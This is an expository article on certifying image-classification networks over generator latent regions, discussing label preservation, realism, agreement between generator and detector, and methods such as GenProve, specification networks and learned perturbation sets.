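# Labels and realism in latent regions used to certify perception networks

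## What a certificate over a latent region says and what it assumes

A perception network is a neural network that takes an image and returns either a class, such as the digit written on an envelope, or a measured quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. Engineers mostly judge one by running it on a test set of labelled images and counting its errors. But a test set is finite, and a network in use will receive images that nobody tested. Researchers in neural network verification try to cover those images with proofs. They use a verifier, which is a program that takes a network and a mathematically defined set of inputs and tries to prove that the network gives the required answer on every input in the set, even when the set is infinite.

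With images, much of the difficulty lies in defining the set. Nobody has a formula for "this street sign, in any amount of snow". One solution is to use a second network, a generator, which turns a short list of numbers (the latent vector, z) into an image G(z). Small changes in z usually make small changes in the image, such as slightly thicker snow or a slight turn of the head. The latent region is a set B of latent vectors, usually a box, a ball or a line segment. The images G(z) for z in B make up an infinite family that a verifier can analyse. A certificate is a proof that the perception network, f, gives the required answer on G(z) for every z in B. Fijalkow (2019) made an early proposal of this kind in *Verification of Neural Networks*, arguing that proofs around the images of a validation set establish robustness only locally.

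Such a proof assumes that the required answer is correct for every image in the family and that the network could encounter each of those images. The verifier cannot test either assumption. Researchers differ on what justifies them. Some treat a certificate only as a fact about how two networks agree. Others build the region so that the label should not change, let the required answer vary with the scene, or have people supply the labels and set the region's limits.

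### The specification and the three verdicts

A handwritten 6 makes a convenient example. Let z be a single number, the angle in degrees by which the generator turns one particular 6, so that z = 0 gives the digit as written and z = 180 gives it upside down. Generators do learn axes like this. In *InfoGAN* (2016), a generator learned from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and one of its latent codes came to control the digit's rotation. Now let B run from 0 to 30 degrees and let the required label y be "6". The requirement is

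for all z in B, f(G(z)) = y.

This is the invariance specification, which requires one fixed answer throughout the latent region. When f returns a measurement, the specification can instead be state-dependent, meaning that the required answer follows the latent variables within a tolerance. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) write out the invariance specification in full in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They start from a real image with a known label and train a generator G that takes this image and z and returns the same scene under a shift such as fog or blur. The classifier f must then give the original label for every z in a ball. G's output feeds directly into f, so the verifier analyzes a single network that maps z to class scores, with the generated image as an intermediate layer.

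*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, which includes a benchmark of this form. It joins a digit classifier to a generator that shears the digit, and the region is a latent ball B. Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification describes what would count as a counterexample, here a z in B with f(G(z)) ≠ y. A verifier can prove that no such z exists, which is a certificate, or find one, which is a counterexample. If it runs out of time or returns "unknown", the result gives no information about f on that region.

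The simplest way for a program to check infinitely many images is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron computes 0.1z − 1 and z lies between 0 and 30. Its value then lies between −1 and 2. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier computes such ranges for every layer of G and then of f, ending with a range for each digit's score. If the whole range for 6 is above the ranges for all other digits, the specification holds. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses this method for a set of latent perturbations around an encoded image.

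The ranges include every possible value, but they can be wider than necessary. If one neuron holds z and another holds 30 − z, their sum is always 30, but interval arithmetic treats them separately and gives a range of 0 to 60. A specification can therefore be true even when the ranges are too wide to prove it. Better verifiers narrow the ranges by splitting the region into pieces or tracking how neurons depend on each other.

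Nothing in this procedure checks whether y is the correct label for the image. In the 2026 contest, a tool lost 150 points for a logically wrong verdict and gained 10 for a right one, and the organisers re-ran the counterexamples to check that the network really gave a forbidden output. For most of the field's history, leaving the label unchecked seemed harmless.

### From invisible to visible changes

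Early work on verification concentrated on pixel changes too small to see. The region was a set of images around a real one, with no pixel differing by more than some ε. The label hardly seemed in doubt, since an image that looks the same has the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. It can fail even for pixel changes if the region is large enough. They turned a 3 into a 5, for example, by altering 20 pixels.

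Most of the changes a camera sees are not small pixel changes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, point out that a system's safety can depend on how it behaves under visible transformations. Their example is a classifier for "is bald", which should give the same answer as a head turns. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) makes the same case for changes in colour and lighting, which alter pixel values by far more than the usual limits allow.

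Enlarging ε does not help. If each pixel is scored from 0 for paper to 1 for ink, rotating the 6 by 30 degrees changes some pixels by nearly 1, because the stroke moves off them completely. A region that includes the rotated image therefore needs an ε near 1. Such a region contains almost every possible image, including all the 3s and 8s, and no useful classifier could give one answer on all of it. Yet the rotation itself is described by one number, its angle. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) abandon pixel limits because such limits miss the low-dimensional structure of many real-world effects.

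A latent region captures that structure, but it includes images that look different from the original, so we can no longer trust the label on the grounds that the image looks the same. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) illustrates certification with rotation by up to 30 degrees, where few people would worry about the label, but the mathematics also allows rotation by up to 180 degrees, where the label could be wrong.

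### Who decides the correct label

Software testers met this difficulty first. To test a program, they need inputs and a way to tell whether the outputs are right. That way of telling is called a test oracle, a term introduced in William Howden's work in 1978, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys work on the problem and defines a test oracle as a partial function, which returns true or false for some runs of a program and is undefined for others. The survey also describes a "ground truth" oracle, which gives the right answer for every run but which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. For a program that squares a number, the oracle is a line of algebra. Where no formula or document will serve, a person has to judge the outputs, and the aim is then to reduce the time this takes.

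Perception falls almost entirely into that last case. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, conclude that it is impossible to specify formally that a classifier correctly classifies pedestrians. It is also impossible to specify formally what makes an image a 6. A generator makes the problem harder because it produces images far faster than anyone can label them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe how tools that generate test images avoid labelling each one. They start from an image with a known label, change it a little, and assume that the label still applies, a property called label preservation. An invariance specification assumes label preservation for infinitely many images at once.

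To state the assumption exactly, one needs a labelling oracle, O. Tramèr and colleagues define it as a function that takes any image and returns either its true label or a special value for images that cannot be labelled. In practice O is usually a group of people, and the special value is their "no label". What a user of f would like to prove is then

for all z in B where O gives G(z) a label, f(G(z)) = O(G(z)).

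No verifier can check this, because O is not a formula. The invariance specification replaces O with the constant y. A certificate for this specification implies the property the user wanted if and only if O never returns a label other than y in B.

Suppose that people shown G(z) for the rotated 6 say 6 from 0 to 80 degrees, cannot tell between 80 and 130, and say 9 from 130 to 180. These angles are invented. A real panel would put the edges elsewhere, and the edges would move with the amount of agreement required. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered digit as having a new label only if more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on it. The general pattern is familiar to people who train image classifiers. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) treats turns of 1 to 30 degrees as helpful for most tasks and large turns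 as unsafe for 6 and 9. For a dataset of house numbers, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) drops rotation altogether from the changes made to training images, as "a wrong invariance for digits such as 6 and 9".

An oracle that follows the writer's intention instead of the reader's judgement would still label an upside-down 6 as a 6, so the label would never change along this axis. Neither oracle is wrong in general. The example uses the reader's judgement because a machine that reads numbers in whatever orientation they arrive has only the image to go on. This choice is part of the specification even when nobody writes it down, and a network can easily end up following the other oracle. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), a network trained on digits turned by 90 and 270 degrees lost only 2 to 3 percent in consistency on 6s and 9s when the experimenters turned them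 upside down.

### Valid, realistic and off-manifold images

The second assumption concerns which images are in the family, and here three words need separating.

Riccio and Tonella define an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's set, however artificial it looks. For example, a 6 made of green dots on a purple background is valid because everybody reads it as a 6, even though such a digit doesn't appear on real envelopes. Their own example is a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal.

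An image is realistic if it could plausibly come from the camera and setting in which the network will be used. For a mail sorter, a scan of a slightly smudged 6, tilted a few degrees, is realistic. A realistic image is not necessarily valid. If rain has turned the digit into a grey blot, the scan is still realistic, but nobody can label it.

An image is off-manifold if it is unlike anything the real image source produces. An example is a 6 whose loop dissolves into a regular grid of grey squares, an artefact of the generator that no pen or scanner would leave. People may still read it as a 6, in which case it is valid as well as off-manifold. A clean 6 lying on its side is unrealistic for a sorter that feeds every envelope upright, but it is not off-manifold, because the scanner would produce it if someone loaded a tray sideways. Realism therefore depends on the setting, and a change in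 how people use the machine can make an unrealistic image realistic.

### What each verdict means

When B runs from 0 to 30 degrees, people label every image in the family a 6. A certificate then proves that f classifies all of those images correctly. If f instead outputs 5 at 20 degrees, that counterexample is an error by f.

If B extends to 110 degrees, it includes images between 80 and 110 degrees that have no correct label. The certificate still proves that f is right wherever people say 6, but it also proves that f outputs 6 on these unlabeled images. This may matter if the system should refuse such images and hand them to a person. A counterexample at 95 degrees doesn't show that f misread the image, because no label is correct there.

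The whole axis, from 0 to 180 degrees, contains a class change, meaning a point whose image has a different correct label from the one specified. At 150 degrees, for example, people say 9. If the verifier certifies f on this region, then f(G(150)) = 6, which is wrong. The certificate proves that f is wrong on every image from 130 to 180 degrees. If f instead agrees with people wherever they give a label, then f(G(150)) = 9, which violates the specification, so no sound verifier can certify f. The same argument applies to any region with a class change. Every network certified on such a region makes at least one error there, so a network that makes no errors cannot be certified. A counterexample has to be labelled before anyone can tell whether the network made an error. Answers of 9 at 150 degrees and 5 at 20 degrees both violate the specification, but only the second is an error.

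Off-manifold images are a less serious problem for a certificate. Suppose the generator has a second latent number for stroke width, and its range extends past that of the training images, so that some of the 6s break up into grey squares. The specification covers all of B, so a certificate still covers whatever real images B contains. But the verifier may return one of the grey squares as a counterexample and withhold the certificate, even though f will never receive that image as input and meets the specification on the real ones. How much this should count against such proofs is disputed.

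A region can also have the opposite fault and leave out real images. The generator only rotates one person's 6. If somebody else writes a 6 with an open loop, no z in B produces that shape, so the specification puts no condition on f there. Even where the generator seems to cover an image, the match is only approximate. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a single latent number traces a thin curve through the space of all such images, so a real scan of the 6 at 20 degrees will almost never coincide with G(20). Wu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that if training goes well enough, then with high probability a real shifted image lies within a small distance β of some generated one. But the certificate applies only to the generated images, and f could change its answer within that distance. Ruling this out would take a further proof that f's answer also holds within β of each generated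 image. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make the general point that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the image model is faithful.

| The region B | What a certificate establishes | What a counterexample establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every image has the specified label (0 to 30 degrees) | f is right on every image in the family | f is wrong on that image |
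| Some images have no label (0 to 110 degrees) | f is right on the labelled images and outputs 6 on the rest | An error only if the image has a label |
| Some images have another label (0 to 180 degrees) | f is wrong on every image that people call 9 | Possibly correct behaviour: a person must label the image |
| Some images are off-manifold | The proof still covers the real images in B | Possibly a failure on an image f will never meet |
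| Some real images are missing | Nothing about the missing images | Nothing about the missing images |

More than one row can apply to the same region. For example, a region may leave out open-looped 6s, include grey debris and extend past 130 degrees. In every row, an "unknown" verdict does not establish how f behaves.

Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator failed. The table adds a third possibility, that both networks worked correctly and the specified label was wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a mismatch between specification and reality common and often unavoidable, and asks for people to check both the generated shifts and the counterexamples. Counterexamples are the easier of the two to check, because each is a single image that a person can judge at a glance. A certificate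 comes with no image. If f classifies the rotated 6 correctly at every angle, the verifier returns a counterexample such as z = 150, and a person who looks at it sees a 9 and discovers the mistake in the specification. If f instead outputs 6 at every angle, the verifier reports success, and the class change stays hidden unless somebody looks for it.

That search is easy on the rotation axis, because a 6 rotated by 150 degrees will predictably look much like a 9. Most latent axes don't have a clear label like "rotation". Akinwande and colleagues note that a box of noise values in a typical generator doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) reports retraining InfoGAN on MNIST and seeing the digit itself change along codes that were meant to control only its style.

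## Certificates as agreement between two networks

If nobody can be sure that the label stays the same along a latent axis, we can interpret a certificate without assuming that it does. On the most modest interpretation, the certificate means only that two networks agree, in that f keeps giving the specified answer for the images G produces along the axis.

This reading is hard to dispute because it makes neither of the two assumptions about labels and realism. But an engineer who wants to know whether f recognises a bald man when he turns his head needs more than agreement between the networks. Their agreement is useful only to the extent that it indicates correctness, which depends on how they came to agree.

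Mirman and colleagues state the view in their 2020 preprint, alongside two more ambitious ones. They also built a verifier that measures agreement between the two networks, which they called ApproxLine. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published a later version as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

### From two photographs to a bound

The experiments use CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald", "young" and "no beard". The generator is the decoder of an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a latent vector (here 32 or 64 numbers) and the decoder network rebuilds the image from it. The perception network is an attribute detector with 40 outputs, one per label. An attribute counts as present when its output is positive.

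To test a network on a turning head, the method starts with a photograph and its mirror image. The encoder maps them to latent vectors e₁ and e₂. The latent region is the line segment between these vectors, e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) for α from 0 to 1. Decoding points along the segment gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles.

The verifier then passes the whole segment through the decoder and the detector, layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix keeps the segment straight, but a ReLU bends it wherever a neuron's value crosses zero. Suppose a neuron's value rises steadily from −1 to 3 along the segment. It crosses zero a quarter of the way along, so after the ReLU it stays at 0 for the first quarter and then climbs to 3. The verifier cuts the segment at that point and records the two pieces as 0.25 and 0.75 of the original.

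The decoder has 74,128 neurons and the detector has 24,676, which produce so many pieces that tracking them all often exhausted the graphics card's memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box that encloses them. It assigns the box their combined share and uses interval arithmetic to propagate the box through the remaining layers.

At the output, the verifier adds up the shares. If pieces making up 0.70 of the segment have a positive "bald" output, pieces making up 0.20 have a negative one, and a box holding the last 0.10 straddles zero, then the detector outputs "bald" on between 0.70 and 0.80 of the segment. The gap between the bounds is the share held in undecided boxes, and it shrinks with fewer or smaller boxes.

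Most verifiers of the time could not do this. They enclosed the images in a convex set, and any convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For a face and its mirror image, that average looks like a double exposure, on which a classifier can't be expected to give a consistent answer. When Mirman and colleagues tried two such methods on a smaller MNIST version of the problem, neither proved anything. On 100 pairs of CelebA photographs, ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart and took under 30 seconds to compute. Unlike bounds from sampling, they hold with certainty.

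The quantity between the bounds is called attribute consistency. For attribute i it is

Cᵢ = the share of z on the segment for which the sign of fᵢ(G(z)) is t.

When Cᵢ = 1, the invariance specification holds for that attribute. In the general definition, t is the sign of the detector's own output at the start of the segment, so the definition uses no human label. If the detector wrongly outputs "not bald" for a bald man along the whole segment, his consistency for "bald" is still 1.

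### One number, three uses

Mirman and colleagues describe three ways to use this number. Someone who trusts the detector can test the generator. If "bald" flips as the head turns, the generator must have drawn hair. Someone who trusts the generator can instead test the detector and count the same flip as the detector's mistake. Someone who trusts neither can still check whether the two are consistent. The calculation is the same in all three cases. Only the user's assumption about which network to trust changes, and the proof does not support that assumption.

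The head-turning test compared four autoencoders, so it assumed the detector was correct. None of the 40 attributes describes which way a head faces, so all 40 should stay constant. In the worst case, 32 of them provably did. The failures occurred because the detector's answer changed somewhere on the segment, not because the bounds were loose. But the test used only one photograph and its reflection, and the result does not show whether the generator or the detector was at fault. A user who trusted the generator could interpret the same failures as bugs in the detector.

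The second test added a moustache, using a method from *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015). They encoded 80,000 training images, averaged the latent vectors of the faces labelled as having a moustache, and subtracted the average for the faces without one. The difference, m, is a direction in latent space along which moustaches appear. The segment ran from the encoding of one photograph to that encoding plus 2m, and the required answer for every attribute other than the moustache was the photograph's own CelebA label.

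Of the 40 attributes, 30 provably stayed constant, including "bald" and "young". "No beard" changed, and the detector gave the required answer for it on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

### The right answer for "no beard"

Those bounds are 0.00006 apart, which is very tight for a pair of networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, but they leave open what the detector should have answered.

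Suppose the man in the photograph was clean-shaven, so the required answer was "no beard" along the whole segment. In everyday English a moustache isn't a beard, and by that definition the detector was wrong on about 16.5% of the segment. If a moustache does count as a beard, the correct answer changes once the moustache is thick enough to notice. The detector was then right on that 16.5%, but it probably switched too late. For example, if people would start to say "beard" halfway along and the detector switched once, at about 83.5%, it was wrong on the 33.5% in between.

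A third possibility is that the generator drew stubble on the chin along with the moustache, since a direction learned from averages can change other attributes too. The 2015 recipe comes with a warning about strongly correlated attributes, and *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 99.96% of CelebA's moustaches belong to faces labelled male.

CelebA's labels don't show whether the labellers counted a moustache as a beard. *Beyond Identity* (2020) found that "no beard" correlates negatively with "mustache" in the labels, which could mean that they did, but could equally mean that many men with moustaches also have beards. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, drew up a more careful scheme that records the area of the beard and the moustache separately and allows a face to have a moustache and no beard.

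Many of the labels are also wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA faces and disagreed about "no beard" on only 34, so the attribute is not especially vague. Yet when the researchers checked 500 faces that CelebA marks as having a beard, they judged 39.2% of those labels to be wrong, compared with 1.19% for faces marked "no beard". A detector trained on CelebA therefore learned what a beard is from many mislabelled examples.

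So 0.835 might reflect the detector's errors, the generator's side effects or a disagreement about the word "beard". More computing power could tighten the bounds, but it would not show which explanation is correct. The bounds describe only how often the detector gave a certain answer, so someone has to look at the faces and decide which answer was right.

### Letting another network supply the answer

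A fixed answer is a poor stand-in for a person who looks at each image. A second network at least responds to the image, and a verifier can analyse it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, build specifications this way. Their example is a car that must brake at stop signs. They propose training a separate network, g, to detect stop signs, and then proving that

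if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call g a specification network. Both networks receive the same image x, and the verifier treats them as one large system of equations.

For the rotated 6, the requirement would become f(G(z)) = g(G(z)). If g outputs 9 once the digit is nearly upside down, the required answer also becomes 9, and it becomes possible to certify a network that classifies every digit as people do. But if g still outputs 6 at 150 degrees, the specification is wrong there, just as it was when the required answer was constant. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their specification network "decides" the class in place of the actual label. They also use a network to test realism. If an autoencoder reconstructs an image badly, the image is treated as unlike the training data and the specification doesn't apply to it.

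Xie and colleagues used very small networks and sought proofs over every possible input, including noise. One property required f to output a class whenever g detected it. On MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the property for all the networks tested, which they attribute to the low resolution. However, if g never detected a stop sign, every f would satisfy the property for that class, so before relying on the proof, one would want to know how often g recognises real signs.

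Later work uses a much larger model for the same purpose. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to score how well a caption fits a picture. One of its specifications requires that whenever f outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" be more strongly present than "ears". CLIP supplies the meaning of both words, so nobody has to label wheels by hand.

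CLIP was trained on different data than f, so it could serve as an independent check on f, but running its image encoder inside the verifier would take too much computation. Mangal and colleagues instead fit a linear map (plus a constant) from f's internal representation of an image to CLIP's, and compute the concept scores from the result. CLIP's text encoder still defines "wheels", but the evidence that wheels are present comes from f's representation. If f's early layers confuse wheels with something else, the check may make the same mistake. Mangal and colleagues test statistically whether the concept scores match human understanding, and for this design that test matters at least as much as the proof.

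### When agreement is evidence of correctness

How much should agreement between two networks reassure anyone? Take a yes-or-no attribute, and suppose that each network is wrong on a share p of images and that both are wrong on a share c. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 1 − 2p + 2c of images. Among the images on which they agree, the share they get wrong is

c / (1 − 2p + 2c).

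With p at 5%, the result depends heavily on c:

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (c) | Networks agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| Half shared | 2.5% | 95% | 2.6% |
| Identical | 5% | 100% | 5% |

As their errors overlap more, the two networks agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. In the last row of the table they never disagree, so comparing them provides no information.

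The same arithmetic applies to a generator and a detector. The generator errs when it changes an attribute that should have stayed fixed, and the detector errs when it misclassifies the image. If the generator draws hair on a bald man and the detector still classifies him as bald, the two errors cancel and the specification holds. A certificate rules out every error that only one network makes, so any errors left in the region are ones that both networks make at the same points. The certificate's usefulness depends on how plausible such shared errors are.

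Xie and colleagues recognize the danger and say it is "crucial" to train the specification network on a different dataset from f. They also recommend using a different architecture and suggest that regulators could publish reference networks. Publishing them would help only as long as developers didn't train f to imitate the reference.

Mirman and colleagues trained both of their networks on CelebA. The autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the photographs, so in the head-turning test the two networks shared images but not labels. The moustache test is less independent, because the direction m and the detector both depend on CelebA's moustache labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues estimate that 9.6% of these labels are wrong, and those errors went into both the direction and the detector.

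Another part of that audit shows that shared label errors can do a lot of damage. For CelebA's "mouth slightly open" label, about 21% of the faces marked as having a closed mouth are mislabelled. Wu, Bezold and colleagues trained four networks with different designs on the faulty labels. All four scored about 94% against the original labels, but between 85% and 86% against corrected ones.

These scores imply a minimum overlap between the two networks' errors. Two networks that each match the original labels on 94% of images can differ from each other on at most 12%. By the corrected labels, each is wrong on at least 14%, so together they make at least 28 errors per 100 images. On a yes-or-no question, the two differ exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so at most 12 of those errors can fall on images that only one network gets wrong. The remaining errors, at least 16, must fall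 on images that both get wrong, with two errors per image. Both networks are therefore wrong on at least 8% of the images despite their different architectures, whereas independent errors would overlap on about 2%.

Changing the training data reduces the correlation between two networks' errors more than changing the architecture does. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard one in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, mostly choosing models of similar accuracy. For each pair, they counted the images that only one network got right. This count was lowest when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and it rose with differences in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order. The pairs with the least correlated errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset. This supports the advice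 from Xie and colleagues, and it suggests that changing only the architecture is a weak precaution against shared errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) also found substantial correlations between the errors of models that share algorithms, training datasets or foundation models, in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*.

Better networks may not solve the problem, because among language models, errors become more alike as capability rises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend. Neither result concerns image classifiers, but both are a reason to measure how much the two networks' errors overlap before letting a very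 capable model define the right answer.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) provides a serious counterargument. It measures how often two networks from separate training runs of the same method disagree on fresh, unlabeled images. This disagreement rate is close to their actual error rate. The two rates are provably equal, on average over training runs, if the combined predictions of many such runs are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no attribute, this equality is the "half shared" row of the table. If the result carried over to a latent region, a certificate of complete agreement would imply that the networks make no errors there.

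The calibration condition probably doesn't hold on a segment of decoded faces, because they come from a different source than the training data. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) tested the condition and found that calibration gets markedly worse under such a change. Checking calibration on the segment would require correct labels, and anyone who had those could measure the errors directly. Calibration is also relative to a set of labels, so networks perfectly calibrated to CelebA's labels for closed mouths would still be wrong about many mouths.

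Separate data creates its own difficulty, because people who collect data separately also define their labels separately. Suppose an engineer follows the advice and checks a CelebA beard detector against a network trained on the more careful facial-hair labels from Wu, Bezold and colleagues. The images would still overlap, since 3,318 of the 5,216 people in the newer collection come from CelebA, but the definitions of a beard may well differ. For a face with a moustache and a bare chin, one network might output "beard" and the other "no beard", and each would be correct according to its own labels. The verifier would return that face as a counterexample, and the engineer would have to decide what counts as a beard.

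## Regions built so that the label should not change

An engineer can avoid arguing about what counts as a beard by choosing changes that don't affect beards, such as changes in lighting. If a latent region contains only pictures of the same man under different lamps, then "beard" is right for all of them or for none. The way the engineer built the region justifies giving every picture the same label without checking each one.

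Most people who build latent regions rely on some form of the argument that the label should not change within the region, and it is the best argument available for an invariance specification. It requires that the intended change not affect the label, as lighting does not affect whether a person has a beard, and that the generator make only that change. Common sense usually settles the first condition. Showing that a trained generator meets the second is much harder, and researchers have tried to do it in several ways.

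### Learning a change from pairs of images

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the change from pairs of images that show the same thing. One of their datasets contains a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings. Any label that doesn't concern the light holds for all 25 photographs of a scene, even if no one has checked each photograph. Another dataset pairs small photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten classes, with copies that software has damaged in one of 12 ways, such as blurring or fogging.

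Their generator takes the original image x together with z and returns a changed image G(z, x). The latent region is a ball of radius ε, so the family of images is

S(x) = {G(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Because the generator G receives the original image x, it only has to learn the change, so it is less likely to redraw the object than a generator that has to produce the whole image. For MNIST, Wong and Kolter built the generator around modules that can only move, rotate or stretch the digit, followed by an ordinary convolutional stage, so it has little capacity to change a 3 into an 8.

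To judge such a family, they compare it with a real changed image x̃ of the same thing. The family has the necessary subset property, with error at most δ, if it contains an image close to x̃:

there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and d(G(z, x), x̃) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. It has the sufficient likelihood property if latent vectors drawn at random from the region give x̃ a high enough probability on average:

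E[p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ λ for some threshold λ.

Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional variational autoencoder leads to both properties. An encoder takes x and x̃ and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors z that describe the change from x to x̃. A prior network takes only x and outputs a distribution over the changes to expect. The generator is the decoder, which rebuilds x̃ from x and z. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt x̃ and pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior's. The latent region is a ball around the prior's mean μ(x), with distance measured in units of the prior's standard deviation σ(x).

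Their Theorem 1 covers the necessary subset property. Suppose that training has brought the expected log-likelihood of the rebuilt image to at least R, and the gap between the two distributions in latent dimension i to at most Kᵢ. Then some z satisfies

‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ ≤ ε and ‖G(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ,

with ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values, r is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ. As training approaches its theoretical limit, ε shrinks to r and δ to 0. So a well-trained generator comes close to reproducing the real changed image somewhere inside the region.

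The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose the average squared error under the encoder's distribution is 0.9, and a ball holds 90% of that distribution. If every point in the ball had an error above 1, the ball alone would push the average above 0.9. At least one point in the ball must therefore have an error of 1 or less. Because the encoder's distribution is close to the prior's, this point also lies near the prior's mean.

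On test photographs, the nearest image in the region differed from the real one by a mean squared error of only 0.005 per pixel for the CIFAR10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. The error was 0.11 for test digits that had been rotated, resized and moved around the frame.

### What the pairs cannot rule out

These results limit what the region leaves out, but they don't prevent it from including images with different labels. For example, the set of all possible images has the necessary subset property with zero error because it contains x̃, but it also contains all images of 3s, 8s and traffic cones.

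The likelihood condition is stricter, because a family that included every image would spread its probability very thinly. But it is still an average, so if a tenth of the region showed a different object and the rest stayed the same, the likelihood of x̃ would fall by at most a tenth. That drop would go unnoticed, because likelihoods of images commonly differ by many orders of magnitude.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge this gap with the example of a function that rises to a height a within an interval of width 2/a² and is zero everywhere else. With a = 100, the peak is 100 but the average is below 0.01. A generator's error could behave the same way, so a low average error doesn't rule out a small part of the latent region where the images are far from x̃. A certificate for the whole region has to cover that part too.

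They also searched each region for the image farthest from x̃, and found average errors of 0.17 for the corruptions and 1.03 for the digits. These errors can't identify a class change, because moving a digit across the frame produces a large pixel error without changing its label, while closing the gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8 by changing only a few pixels.

Their choice of radius makes class changes more likely. They set ε to the largest value that any pair in a validation set needed, because they considered a region that is too large generally better than one that is too small. That is sensible for training a network to resist attacks, but for a certificate, a larger region is more likely to include images with another label or none. In the CIFAR10 model, at least, an engineer could shrink the region meaningfully, because different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre.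 A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur and defocus blur but excludes snow, frost and fog.

### Directions that change one thing gradually

GenProve's segments run between the encodings of two images, and Yuan and colleagues object that suitable pairs can be hard to get. To certify a dog classifier against changes of posture, for example, one would need photographs of the same dog standing and lying down. Yuan and colleagues also worry that a face may change gender as it turns along the segment, or that the generator may produce an image rotated by 90 degrees between a picture and a copy rotated by 30.

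Their own tool, GCert, starts from a single image and searches for latent directions with two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving along the direction changes only one feature of the image, and continuity means that the feature changes gradually.

GCert finds independent directions by computing the generator's Jacobian J at z. This matrix gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. GCert splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix and noise, then uses the singular vectors of the low-rank matrix, which are perpendicular to each other, as the directions. A generator of 256-by-256-pixel faces had about 35 such directions, while one trained on CIFAR10 had between two and four. For weather, GCert trains a separate generator for each effect, such as rain.

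Moving z along one of these directions doesn't move it along the others, but may still change more than one attribute that people have a word for. If the generator has learned to lengthen the hair whenever it turns the head, a single direction can do both. The Jacobian also describes only the effect of tiny steps from z, so the direction may have a different effect farther along the segment.

Continuity has an exact definition. For some constant C and all z and z′,

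(1/C) · ‖z − z′‖ ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖,

where D measures the difference in content between two images. Yuan and colleagues add a term to the generator's training that keeps intermediate images near the shortest path between the images at the ends, and they prove that this gives continuity.

This largely answers the worry about the 90-degree view. Along a segment, the images can change by a total of at most C² times the distance between the images at its ends. The estimate of C for the MNIST generator was 2. If we measure D in degrees of rotation, a segment from an upright digit to one turned by 30 degrees can therefore include at most 120 degrees of turning, while going to 90 degrees and back to 30 would take 150. The estimate comes from 10,000 sampled inputs, so it isn't a proven bound, but it is good evidence against large detours.

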